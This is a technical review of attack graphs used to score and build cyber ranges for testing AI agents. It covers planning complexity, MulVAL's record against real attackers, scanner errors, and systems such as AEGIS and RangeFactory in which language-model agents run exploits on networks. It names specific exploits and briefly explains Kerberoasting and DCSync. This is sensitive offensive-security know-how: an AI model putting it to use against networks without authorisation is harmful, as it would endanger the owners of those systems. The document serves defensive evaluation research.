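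Shared steps cause similar errors in probabilities. Suppose the attacker can reach A and B only through C, the exploit against C works half the time, and the later steps always work. The attacker has a 50% chance of getting both, but a program that treats A and B as independent calculates 25%.

*Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) avoids this error by using a state graph. It treats the graph as a Markov decision process, in which the attacker chooses some steps and chance determines others. A program repeatedly updates each state's probability of success from those of the states that can follow it. A scorer could use the result as the best success rate any agent could expect on a range with unreliable exploits.

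### Blocking every route

A tester might score a defending agent by comparing its repairs with the smallest set of exploits whose removal would block every route. Jha and colleagues proved that finding this set is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check) even in a state graph. Each route uses a set of exploits, and the defender must remove at least one from each set, which is the hitting set problem again. The problem remains hard in a state graph because the same exploit can appear on many edges, and removing it deletes all of them.

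They also give a greedy algorithm with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. The usual greedy method for finding a hitting set repeatedly picks the item that appears in the most sets not yet hit. For *r* sets, it picks at most about 1 + ln *r* times as many items as necessary. With 500,000 routes, that limit is about 14 times the minimum, which is too loose for a score, although the method often does much better.

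It is much easier to check whether a given set of repairs is enough. A program can delete the blocked exploits from a logical graph, run the marking process again and see whether it still marks the goal. The same test shows whether every route depends on a given exploit.

### Attacks as a planning problem

AI researchers studied the same questions in automated planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Actions have preconditions, and they add and delete facts, so an exploit is an action and a route is a plan. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, worked out how hard planning is under different restrictions. In terms of attacks, the results are:

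| What exploits can do | Does any route exist? | Is there a route of at most *k* steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove facts | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only add facts, but may require a fact to be absent | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Only add facts, and never require a fact to be absent | Polynomial | NP-complete |

A program can solve a PSPACE-complete problem with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. These problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

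The last row describes a monotonic model, in which it is easy to tell whether the attacker can reach the goal but not how quickly. The middle row adds conditions that require something to be absent. These make it harder to tell whether the goal is reachable, even if no exploit removes anything, because the attacker may have to avoid gaining a fact that would rule out a later step. The order and choice of exploits therefore matter again.

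These results measure difficulty relative to the size of the network's description, not the size of the graph. Dijkstra's algorithm is fast relative to the size of the state graph, but that graph may be exponentially larger than the description, so the hard part is building it.

All of these problems assume that the planner knows the whole network, but an agent on a range usually has to discover it. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) surveys models for automated penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission. Hoffmann reports that companies in this industry have used classical planning, which assumes complete knowledge, since 2010. Classical planning can find dangerous combinations of known vulnerabilities but does not model the attacker's uncertainty.

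*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann) uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) to represent the attacker's uncertainty about the network's configuration. The planner keeps a probability for each possible configuration and updates the probabilities after every scan or exploit. This is more realistic but much harder to compute. Other models fall in between, for example by letting actions fail at random while assuming the attacker knows the configuration.

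An efficiency score based on the shortest route in the graph would penalise an agent for lacking information that nobody could have had at the start. Suppose only one of twenty identical-looking front servers is vulnerable. An attacker who knows which one needs a single attempt, while an attacker who can only find out by trying needs 10.5 attempts on average. Counting only successful exploits avoids this penalty, but then an agent can guess carelessly without losing points.

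### What NP-hardness means after October 2026

Proving that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is at least as hard as many others, but not how long those others must take to solve. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Whether one exists for the NP-complete problems is the P versus NP question. It was still publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

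Even if no polynomial-time algorithm exists, there could be one that takes much less than exponential time. Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard reason to doubt this. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case.

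In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For *n* variables and *m* conditions, it is

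(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

A clique is a group of nodes in which every node connects to every other. The hypothesis implies that finding the largest clique in a graph of *n* nodes takes exponential time, and therefore that finding the attack route that requires taking the fewest servers does too. Replacing each node with a server, and giving each unconnected pair of servers a secret that only those two hold, turns the clique problem into an attack problem. An attacker who needs every secret must take at least one server from each unconnected pair, so the remaining servers form a clique. The fewest servers the attacker can take is therefore *n* minus the size of the largest clique.

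That argument no longer works. In this special case, the new algorithm in theory runs in less than exponential time. The problem needs one variable per server, one condition per secret, and a number of extra variables proportional to *n* to count the servers taken.

For logical graphs in general, a simple translation into 3-SAT needs at least one variable for each derivation, and *N* hosts can have about *N*² derivations, so the new algorithm could be slower than searching through every set of privileges. Fortnow likewise points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some well-known NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. He adds that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true without it. Finding the cheapest route may therefore still take exponential time in the worst case, but the standard argument that it must do so has lost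 its support.

The refutation makes no practical difference to a scorer. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still equal *n* at 65,536 variables and would fall to three quarters of *n* only at 2⁶⁴ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's actual parameters that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method practical solvers use, which learns a new condition from each dead end.

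The refutation doesn't affect the size of a state graph, even in theory, because a program that writes out the graph has to write every state.

### Exact solvers, bounds and samples

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular range may be much easier. With 20 independent exploits, Dijkstra's algorithm handles about a million states, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The algorithm can work out each state's successors from the logical graph as it goes, so the state graph doesn't have to be built first.

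For larger graphs, a tester can use an integer programming solver, a program that finds the cheapest choice of whole numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. Let *x*(*d*) be 1 if the route uses derivation *d* and 0 if not, and let *y*(*f*) be 1 if the route obtains privilege *f*. The solver minimises the sum of *c*(*d*) · *x*(*d*) under these constraints:

- *y*(goal) = 1.
- For each privilege *f*, *y*(*f*) is at most the sum of *x*(*d*) over the derivations *d* of *f*.
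- For each derivation *d* and each privilege *g* that it needs, *x*(*d*) ≤ *y*(*g*).

Further constraints order the privileges so that two of them can't justify each other. The number of constraints is roughly proportional to the size of the logical graph, but solving them can take exponential time.

Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the cost. In the example with A, B and C, this bound is 7, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds the route through C.

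If the exact minimum cost takes too long to compute, two bounds are easier to find. The formula that adds up the preconditions' costs gives an upper bound, and replacing the sum with the largest precondition cost gives a lower bound. In the example, these bounds are 8 and 4, so an agent whose route had a cost of 8 would have an efficiency between 50% and 100%. The true figure is 7/8, or 87.5%. A tester should report such a range instead of treating either bound as the optimum. If an agent finds a route with a cost below the upper bound, that cost becomes the new upper bound, as long as the graph contains all the route's steps.

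Sampling helps with questions about typical routes. *It Is Time To Steer* (Palma and Angelini, 2023) describes a system that starts analysing attack paths before the graph is complete and uses the analyst's question to choose which paths to generate next, so the analyst can get an approximate answer early.

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample, not on the total number of routes. If a tester samples 1,000 routes at random to estimate what share of all routes pass through the web server, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the graph has 500,000 routes or a trillion. This requires every route to have the same chance of being chosen. Suppose one front server leads to the goal by a single route and another by nine. A program that picks either server with equal probability will choose the single route half the time, although it is only one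 of ten. If the program can count the routes that follow each choice, it can correct this by weighting the choices by those counts.

Sampling is a poor way to find the lowest-cost route. If only one route in a million has the lowest cost, a random sample of 1,000 routes has a 0.1% chance of including it. The lowest cost in the sample is still an upper bound on the true minimum, but an agent could easily find a route with a lower cost.

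## Have attack graph predictions matched what attackers achieved?

In the first test of an attack graph tool against real attacks, MulVAL's predictions were badly wrong. Attackers gained full control of 29% of the hosts where MulVAL had ruled it out, but only 8% of the hosts where it had found a way to do so. MulVAL wrongly ruled out hosts because vulnerabilities were missing from its input and because of a wrong assumption about which privileges an exploit gives.

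### Two days of attacks on 199 hosts

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's output for eight networks on a cyber range with what two teams of experts achieved there in November 2012. Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test of this kind. The closest was *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2011), which used MulVAL's graphs to estimate how likely an attacker was to break into each of seven university servers. Nobody attacked the servers. Zhang and colleagues compared the estimates with scan reports and the system administrator's judgement, and changed their model when the administrator disagreed, so the final agreement is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

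The eight networks in the 2012 test belonged to fictitious organisations and contained 199 target hosts. The hosts ran various versions of Windows and Linux with ordinary office and server software, some of it a decade out of date. Scripts simulated employees who opened every attachment and clicked every link they received.

Most of MulVAL's input came from the files the range's builders used to set up the networks. Sommestad and Sandström took the permitted connections from the firewall settings and the vulnerabilities from Nexpose, a commercial scanner. They searched the resulting graphs to a depth of 60 steps and found 495,360 routes.

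One attacking team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from a network unit of the Swedish armed forces. They had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks, using only public tools and known exploits. They logged 134 break-in attempts and compromised 40 hosts, gaining root or equivalent rights on all of them.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Hosts taken | Hosts not taken | Share taken |
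|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 6/80 = 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 34/119 = 29% |

MulVAL's prediction matched the outcome for 91 of the 199 hosts (46%). Predicting that the attackers would take no hosts would have been right for 159 (80%).

Much of this is due to Nexpose missing one Windows vulnerability, CVE-2008-4250, which the attackers used to take over 24 of the 40 hosts they compromised. These 24 are presumably all among the 34 that MulVAL wrongly ruled out, since a graph can't contain a vulnerability missing from its input. Without them, the attackers took 10 of 95 "impossible" hosts (11%) and 6 of 80 "possible" ones (8%), so the predictions would look uninformative rather than backwards.

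### Correcting the errors one at a time

Sommestad and Sandström next examined why MulVAL had missed 34 of the 40 hosts. In all 34 cases, the attackers had used a vulnerability that Nexpose had not reported. Adding these vulnerabilities by hand fixed only seven of the predictions.

For the other 27 hosts, MulVAL now showed that an attacker could run code, but not with full control. It treated every remote exploit as giving the rights of some ordinary user, and only exploits launched from within a host as giving root. In reality, all the vulnerabilities that Nexpose had missed can give an attacker full control in one step. When Sommestad and Sandström corrected this as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 hosts. (Their conclusion says "all but one", without explaining the difference.)

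| Correction | Hosts predicted, out of the 40 taken |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Add the vulnerabilities that the scanner missed | 13 |
| Also correct the privileges that the exploits give | 40 |

MulVAL's inference method was the same before and after the corrections, so the missing hosts were due to the facts and rules it was given. This fits the proof that a monotonic model finds every attainable privilege, provided that its facts and rules are correct.

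However, the corrected result is not a successful prediction, because Sommestad and Sandström added exactly the vulnerabilities they knew the attackers had used. A tester who prepares a graph before the attack does not know which vulnerabilities the attackers will use.

They also do not report how the full correction affected the hosts that nobody compromised. They do say that if any level of access counts as a compromise, MulVAL predicts the compromise of all 40 hosts, but also of the vast majority of the others. The correction might have had a similar effect, because it turns ordinary access into full control. Finding all 40 would then be less impressive, because a program that marked every host as attainable would find them too.

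Even the 13 predictions that were correct after the first correction gave too long a route to the right privilege. MulVAL's routes to full control of those hosts included either a second exploit that raised the attacker's rights or an administrator account reused from elsewhere in the network, and the real attackers needed neither. Someone using the graph to score an agent would therefore be comparing the agent's route with one that has unnecessary steps.

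Sommestad and Sandström argue that this was not just a test of the scanner, Nexpose, because MulVAL still missed 27 hosts with the scanner's omissions repaired, and because researchers had promoted attack graphs precisely on the grounds that a scanner could supply the input automatically. Both points are fair, but the second matters less on a cyber range, where the tester can use other sources of input.

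### Why a failed attack proves little

The attackers didn't take 74 of the hosts that MulVAL marked as possible, but they may have lacked the time, skill or luck to do so. MulVAL was therefore right about at least 8% of the hosts it marked as possible, and may have been right about all of them. For the same reason, it was wrong about at least 29% of the hosts it ruled out.

The attackers' logs don't narrow this range much, because the teams rarely tried the exploits in the graph against those hosts. They mostly guessed passwords, sent malicious emails and attacked web applications. Sometimes they scanned a host and found nothing they thought worth trying. Their 134 attempts could have tested only a tiny fraction of the 495,360 routes.

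In a later experiment, the results depended heavily on the attacker. Holm and Helgeson (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, ran four automated attack programs on identical copies of a 56-host network. Each run lasted six hours and began with access to one workstation. Lore, developed at their own institute, compromised 97% of the hosts on average. Caldera, a widely used open-source program, compromised 7%, and the other two compromised none. A tester who had only Caldera's logs might have concluded that most of the network was secure.

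Comparing predictions with attacks also takes a lot of work, and researchers still publish models without doing it. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a program that simulates attacks and defences on a graph, but leaves its predictive accuracy untested. Testing it would require an attacker that follows the same strategy in the simulator and on the real range, and such an attacker is difficult to build. A smaller check found that the simulator wrongly spread false alarms evenly across hosts and attack steps, when on the range they were concentrated in certain steps and on users' machines.

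### What scanners miss and what they overstate

Other scanners also miss vulnerabilities, as Nexpose did. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues tested seven scanners on a network of 28 hosts in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning* (2011) and concluded that automated scanning can't accurately identify every vulnerability. Sommestad and Sandström cite this study for an estimate that scanners detect about half. The scanners did better on Windows than on Linux, and Holm and colleagues considered them usable if they could log in to the hosts.

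Newer scanners also disagree widely. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compares seven scanners for containers, which are isolated software packages often used to build ranges. Its main measure is the Jaccard index, the number of vulnerabilities that both scanners in a pair report divided by the number that at least one reports. The most similar pair, Trivy and Grype, scored 69.4%, so almost a third of their combined findings came from only one of them. Another pair had no findings in common, so no vulnerability appeared in all seven reports.

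Part of the disagreement comes from scanners using different names for the same flaw. But even when the comparison was limited to vulnerabilities with a standard catalogue number, the best score rose only to 76%. The paper recommends combining scanners whose results differ. For an attack graph, this would add real routes that one scanner misses, but it would also add every scanner's false alarms.

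Many vulnerabilities that scanners report don't lead to a working exploit. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (2017), Holm and Sommestad used scan results to choose exploits for 204 hosts on a cyber range. Only eight of 1,223 attempts succeeded, and all eight used the same exploit, ms08_067_netapi.

*A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) extended the experiment to 1,179 hosts and to exploits that need a user to open a file or visit a website. OpenVAS, an open-source scanner, logged in to the hosts and reported 719,132 vulnerabilities. Holm and Rodhe matched these with exploits in Metasploit, an attack toolkit, and made 5,839 attempts, of which 185 (3.2%) succeeded.

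That rate somewhat understates how often the exploits could work. An exploit may have dozens of variants for different versions of its target. When the right one couldn't be selected automatically, Holm and Rodhe tried them all, so some attempts were bound to fail. If each pairing of an exploit and a host is counted once, at most 185 of 4,945 pairs (3.7%) worked. Holm and Rodhe also left most settings at their defaults, which an expert or a capable AI agent might adjust. Even if skilled attackers succeeded ten times as often, most of the pairs would still fail.

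The exploits also varied greatly in reliability. The ms08_067_netapi exploit worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while EternalBlue, another Windows exploit, worked in 33 of 236. ms08_067_netapi targets CVE-2008-4250, the vulnerability that Nexpose missed in the 2012 test. A scan that reports thousands of flaws of no use to an attacker can therefore still miss the one that is easiest to exploit.

Protections on the host explain some of the failures. According to *HAVE* (2026), which presents a system for checking whether vulnerabilities are exploitable on a particular host, no single protection works against every type of flaw. For example, a stack canary is a hidden value that reveals when a program's memory has been overwritten. It protects strongly against stack overflows but not at all against format string attacks, which abuse the way a program prints text. Two hosts with the same vulnerable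 program can therefore need different entries in the graph.

### Modern scanners and rules written by language models

Stevanovic and Wachter tested MulVAL with newer inputs on 54 web-hacking tasks. They collected facts with Trivy, the code analyser Semgrep and the network scanner Nmap, and had two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, draft the rules. They reported a path to the goal for every task, 53.7% coverage and 83.9% noise, but the meaning of these results depends on how they measured them.

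A goal counted as reachable if at least one path ended in a compromise of the target. Every task was designed to be solvable, so a program that always answered "reachable" would also have scored 100%. The test included no secure application on which MulVAL could have raised a false alarm.

To measure coverage, they read each task's source code and published solutions and noted which classes of vulnerability a solver needed, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. They then calculated what fraction of these classes appeared in at least one path. Coverage was complete for 28 tasks, half for two and zero for 24, which gives an average of (28 + 2 × 0.5)/54 = 53.7%. In the 24 tasks with zero coverage, the graph showed a way to the goal without any of the vulnerabilities that the known solution uses.

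A path counted as noise if it contained none of the required classes, so every path was noise in the 24 tasks with zero coverage. For the overall average to be 83.9%, the other 30 tasks must have averaged about 71%. Even when a graph included a required class, then, most of its paths on average did not. Stevanovic and Wachter did not test these paths, so the 83.9% measures how far the graphs differ from the published solutions, not how many of their paths are false.

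The 54 tasks did not test the features that distinguish a network from a single application. None required an attacker to move between hosts or reuse a stolen password, and 50 needed only one class of vulnerability. MulVAL's graphs included the class needed in 27 of those 50 tasks, or 54%. If a route across a network needed three such vulnerabilities, and the graph had an independent 54% chance of including each, it would contain the whole route only 16% of the time. However, company networks mostly run standard software with catalogued flaws, which scanners may find more easily than mistakes in custom-written web applications.

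It is also unclear which part of the process to improve, because the scanners may have missed a flaw, the conversion into facts may have lost it, or the rules may not have covered it. Stevanovic and Wachter checked the web rules by hand but did not measure their accuracy. Unlike Sommestad and Sandström, they did not correct the possible causes one at a time.

### Attacks that the rules leave out

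An attack graph will miss an attack that no rule covers, even if its input facts are perfect. Tayouri and colleagues examined 938 publications from 2005 to 2021 that mention MulVAL to find out how many kinds of attack it could represent. They found 38 that extended the tool, and 257 attack rules in total, including the original ones.

Tayouri and colleagues compared these MulVAL rules with ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. The rules represented 42 of 205 techniques, or 20%. They concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

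| Tactic | Techniques | Expressed by MulVAL rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 9 | 5 |
| Execution | 10 | 5 |
| Privilege escalation | 12 | 4 |
| Credential access | 14 | 7 |
| Lateral movement | 9 | 3 |
| All other tactics | 151 | 18 |

For scoring an agent, the 20% figure understates MulVAL's coverage in one respect, because many of the missing techniques give the attacker no new privilege. MulVAL had no rules for any of the ten reconnaissance techniques, but an attack graph doesn't need a node for looking up a company's employees. The five tactics listed separately in the table most directly change what an attacker controls, and the rules expressed 24 of their 54 techniques, or 44%. MulVAL's rules also tended to cover the popular techniques. Out of 2,390 recorded cases of an attacker group using a particular technique, 34% involved one that MulVAL could express.

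In another respect, the 20% overstates the rules' coverage, because a technique counted as expressed if the rules could represent even one way of carrying it out. A tester also can't simply load all 257 rules together, because some are duplicates and different researchers used the same terms differently. For example, "user" means an account on a host in some rules and a person in others.

Many of the rules cover specialized systems. Two papers, on networked 3D printers and on machine learning systems, contributed 107 of the 257 rules. Later extensions, such as *ATAG* and *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, also cover specialized systems, and *MIRAGE* (2023) added rules for firmware, the software built into devices. These extensions are useful for ranges that contain such systems, but are of little use for an ordinary office network.

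Language models could supply missing rules faster. Stevanovic and Wachter generated a general layer of rules from the ATT&CK catalogue, with one file per technique, and *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* turns written accounts of attacks into rules. But a rule for a technique can have the wrong preconditions or give the wrong privilege. In 2012, MulVAL had a rule for remote exploits, but it gave the wrong privileges, and that error alone was enough to hide 27 hosts.

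### When the range's builder supplies the facts

The range's builder chose what to install on each host, while a scanner has to infer it from the outside or from the installed files. If the builder writes the facts used to generate the graph, it should no longer miss vulnerabilities they planted or list ones that a scanner only guessed from a version number. Connections and accounts can come from the configuration files, as they largely did in the 2012 test.

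In that test, a complete list of vulnerabilities would have corrected the predictions for seven of the 34 missed hosts. The other 27 also needed the right privileges. A builder could supply both. In the remote-exploit rule that Ou and colleagues published, the attacker gains the privileges of the account that runs the vulnerable service, so naming the correct account should lead to the correct privileges.

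Other errors would remain:

- The builder may not know about every weakness, especially in old software.
- A planted vulnerability may not be exploitable, because of a protection on the host or an unsuitable exploit. The builder has to try the exploit on the running range to find out.
- The rules may not cover an attack that works, however accurate the facts are.
- A route may fail because an earlier step destroys something that a later step needs.

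Some builders now take their facts from successful attacks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents assemble networks from separate vulnerable programs. The system records what each exploit depends on and what it gives the attacker, then checks that the attack works from start to finish. It has produced 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. The check is good evidence that the intended route exists, but each chain is a single sequence of steps, and running it doesn't show whether there are other routes.

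An unintended route can also affect more of a range than its builder expects, because builders often copy hosts from templates. The 199 hosts in the 2012 test came from 88 templates, so an overlooked flaw in one template could recur on every host made from it.

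## How can a range's builders check the graph against the running network?

The builders can try the graph's exploits on the running network. They know every host, account and firewall rule they set up, can log in anywhere, and can reset the network after each test. This lets them remove exploits that don't work from the graph and find many that it lacks, but testing can't prove that the graph is complete.

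When Holm and Helgeson compared attack programs, they reset the range before each of their 283 tests. They restored every machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state, and then checked that the network was in the same condition as before. An exploit that crashed a service in one test therefore couldn't affect the next. They also made four copies of the network so they could test four programs at once.

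The list of hosts and accounts came from the range's own records. These records listed what people had put on the range but left out DefaultAccount and Guest, two accounts that come with Windows.

The machines can also differ from the plan, so the builder's files need checking too. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the host where the attacker entered should have had a monitoring program like the other hosts, but it had none. The team therefore tested a different scenario from the one it had modelled. Because of another mishap, the range never reported one type of attack step, connecting to another subnet.

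### Generating the network and the graph together

If a single specification produces both the network and the graph, the two should agree. ALPACA, a range generator from 2019, takes this approach. *Toward AI-Based Scenario Management for Cyber Range Training* (Hannay, Stolpe and Yamin, 2021) explains that ALPACA has a database of the conditions before and after each exploit and uses automated planning techniques to chain the exploits into attack graphs. The user chooses a starting state (such as access to a database), a goal (such as a root shell) and settings such as the length of a password. ALPACA then writes the files needed to build a machine with suitable vulnerabilities.

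However, ALPACA handles only one host at a time. It can generate several ways to get from an ordinary account to root on a host, but no routes across a network.

*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a way to generate whole networks. The designer lists the types of subsystem and the constraints between them, and a program called Alloy searches for all networks up to a given size that satisfy the constraints. Each vulnerability has an entry listing the capabilities an attacker needs to exploit it and the capabilities the attacker gains. For example, a flaw in the web server requires no capabilities and gives initial access, and a flaw in sudo, a program for running commands as another user, requires initial access and gives root access. A program could translate these entries directly into the derivations of a logical graph. Skandylas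 and Asplund have published 100,000 sample networks.

*Building next generation Cyber Ranges with CRACK* (Russo, Costa and Armando, 2020) presents CRACK, a framework that adds checks before and after the network is built. The designer describes the hosts and vulnerabilities in a specification language. CRACK translates the specification into logic and verifies that the scenario meets its training objectives. It then deploys the network and runs automated tests to see whether the machines behave as specified.

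| System | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ALPACA | According to the database, the chosen vulnerabilities lead from the start to the goal | The database is right, and the host has no other weaknesses |
| Skandylas and Asplund's generator | Every network satisfies the designer's constraints | Each vulnerability requires and gives what the designer declared |
| CRACK | The specification meets the objectives, and the deployed network passes the tests | The specification and the tests cover everything that matters |

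None of these systems can rule out a route that uses something outside the specification. For example, a generator that installs Linux to run one vulnerable web program also installs other software that an attacker might be able to use. Tests based on the specification can confirm that the planned weaknesses are present, but someone has to search the running network to find unplanned ones.

### Testing each exploit alone

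AEGIS, the attack planner that Tung and colleagues built for the Singapore Armed Forces, searches the running network. They used it to prepare CIDeX 2025, a defence exercise on a network with 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows workstations and 5 network appliances. Because they ran the exercise, they could give AEGIS administrator access to the platform that hosted the machines.

AEGIS first logs in to each host and lists its software, services and open ports. It then runs port scans from each host to every other to find which connections the network actually allows. These scans can reveal firewall mistakes that are not apparent from the configuration files. In the example network, they would show that the database server was open to the internet if the tester also scanned from the attacker's starting point.

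The published scan command uses Nmap's default settings, which cover only the 1,000 most common TCP ports, so it could miss a vulnerable service on an unusual port. A tester could avoid this by scanning the ports that AEGIS found open when it logged in to the hosts.

AEGIS next looks for exploits. For each program and version, it searches the web for catalogued vulnerabilities and public attack code, then uses language models to judge which results are relevant and how easy the code would be to use. It instructs the models to select results to exclude rather than results to include. This bias toward keeping candidates is sensible for building a ground truth, because an unnecessary candidate adds one test, while a wrongly discarded one leaves a gap in the graph.

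Language models also propose up to five misconfigurations to exploit on each host, and up to five ways to trick the user of each workstation. On this network, that allows up to 46 × 5 + 30 × 5 = 380 candidates in addition to the software exploits.

AEGIS then tests each exploit separately. It attacks from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall can't make a working exploit fail. If the exploit is meant to raise an attacker's privileges on a host, AEGIS provides an ordinary account there to start from. A language-model agent carries out the exploit and tries to write a file to a particular place on the target. AEGIS then uses its administrator access to check whether the file exists, instead of relying on the agent's report.

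For exploits that raise privileges on Linux, the file goes into a directory where only root can write. For remote exploits, it goes into a directory where ordinary users can also write, so its existence doesn't show which privileges the exploit gave. Recording the file's owner would show this, and would have exposed the wrong assumption about privileges that made MulVAL miss 27 hosts in the Swedish test. Comparing the running services before and after each test would also show whether the exploit stops a service that another exploit needs.

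After a successful test, a language model writes down the shells and connections the exploit requires and the shells it gives. The test proves that the exploit worked, but not that this description is correct. *RangeFactory* is stricter and has a second agent test what the attacker can do after each successful exploit. For example, the agent makes the compromised host contact a chosen address to confirm that the attacker can reach other machines from there. The system uses only confirmed capabilities when it assembles an attack chain. In an audit of 150 finished ranges, the recorded conditions and capabilities matched the observed attack in 142 (95%).

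A failed test is weaker evidence, because the agent may have made a mistake. When a second model retried 150 ranges that had failed RangeFactory's final check, it completed the attack in 12 of them. Builders might therefore do best to keep failed exploits on a separate list of unconfirmed steps. These steps would not count towards the privileges an agent should gain, but a scorer would know to investigate if an agent made one work.

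### From single exploits to whole routes

The tested exploits form a graph of shells. With 46 hosts and two levels of access, there are 92 possible shells on the network. If an administrator's shell can do everything an ordinary one can, each host is in one of three conditions, which gives 3⁴⁶, or about 9 × 10²¹, combinations. AEGIS doesn't list them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to decide which exploits to run on the real network. Each round has four steps:

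1. Choose an exploit, favouring those with a high estimated value but also giving some weight to those the search has rarely tried.
2. Run the exploit on the range.
3. Use the result to update the value of the steps that led to it.
4. List the exploits that are now possible.

The first estimates come from the graph. The value of exploit *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *p* · *γ* · *V*(*s*′),

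where *p* is the confidence that the exploit will work, *γ* = 0.9 is a discount that favours short routes, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best exploit available afterwards. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a single exploit with 50% confidence has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A route of two exploits with 80% confidence each has a value of (0.8 × 0.9)² = 0.52, so AEGIS would initially prefer the longer route.

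The search typically ends after two to four steps, and operators often stop it once they see a route they like. This is enough for an exercise, which needs only a few good routes, but it leaves most of the graph's routes untested.

Testing all of them would usually be impossible. With *k* exploits, a tester needs *k* tests to try each one alone, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with *k*. Consider again the line of 20 hosts with two exploits per host, which has 40 exploits and 1,048,576 routes. Tung and colleagues report that each action takes AEGIS 10 to 20 minutes. On one copy of the network, the tests would take:

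| What to test | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each exploit alone | 40 | 7–13 hours |
| Four complete routes, chosen to include every pair of consecutive exploits | 80 | 13–27 hours |
| All routes, with a snapshot at every choice to avoid repeating steps | 2,097,150 | 40–80 years |

The second option works because a few routes can cover many pairs. If the two exploits on each host are A and B, one route uses A on every host, another uses B on every host, and two more alternate, one starting with A and the other with B. Together, the four routes include AA, AB, BA and BB for every pair of neighbouring hosts. If a route fails partway, the builder can log in to the next host and continue from there. These tests would find any exploit that consistently interferes with the next one, but they could miss conflicts between steps further apart.

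Testing takes longer if the tester first has to find out which exploits work. In Holm and Rodhe's experiment, at most 3.7% of exploit-host pairings worked. At that rate, finding 40 working exploits would mean testing about 1,080 candidates, which would take 8 to 15 days on one copy of the network, or 18 to 36 hours on ten. Planning attacks by hand has still taken much more work. Tung and colleagues report that experts spent up to 30 person-months on two attack paths for the 2025 exercise.

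Repeating an exploit from instructions is faster than working it out from scratch. In *RangeFactory*, deploying a range and making a first attempt at a complete three-step attack took an average of 16.2 minutes, because the agent had instructions from earlier successes with each exploit.

Even so, many of these attacks failed. Each exploit had worked alone, and the system had discarded combinations with known conflicts, but only 1,148 of the 1,840 candidate ranges (62%) passed the complete test. In a separate sample of 200, the hosts and connections worked as planned in 190. The agent completed the attack at the first attempt in only 89 of these, and in another 31 after a diagnosis of the failure.

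A chain can fail because an exploit needs a tool that the previously compromised host doesn't have. It can also fail because the target must connect back to the attacker, and the firewall allows that connection to the machine used in the single test but not to the attacker's new position. Both are missing preconditions, which a builder can add to the graph as facts. Recording them also helps with later ranges. Without a record of earlier conflicts, 21 of 24 recurred in RangeFactory's next batch of ranges, but with a record, only eight did.

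The builder can also generate the graph first and test it afterwards. *Automated Vulnerability Testing via Executable Attack Graphs* describes AVRA, a tool that builds a graph from data about the hosts and the network, then launches exploits along individual paths. These tests can show that a path works, but they will rarely reveal one that is missing from the graph.

### What AEGIS missed and what it found

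On the exercise network, the two AEGIS scenarios compromised 3 and 4 hosts, while two scenarios written by people compromised 11 and 28. AEGIS relies mainly on public exploits for catalogued vulnerabilities, so it missed attacks that abuse the normal design of a Windows domain.

One of these is Kerberoasting. Any user in the domain can request a ticket for a service, and part of the ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. An attacker with a ticket can test password guesses against it on their own computer, without triggering limits on failed logins. Another is DCSync. An attacker with the necessary rights poses as a domain controller (a server that manages the domain's accounts) and asks a real one for password data.

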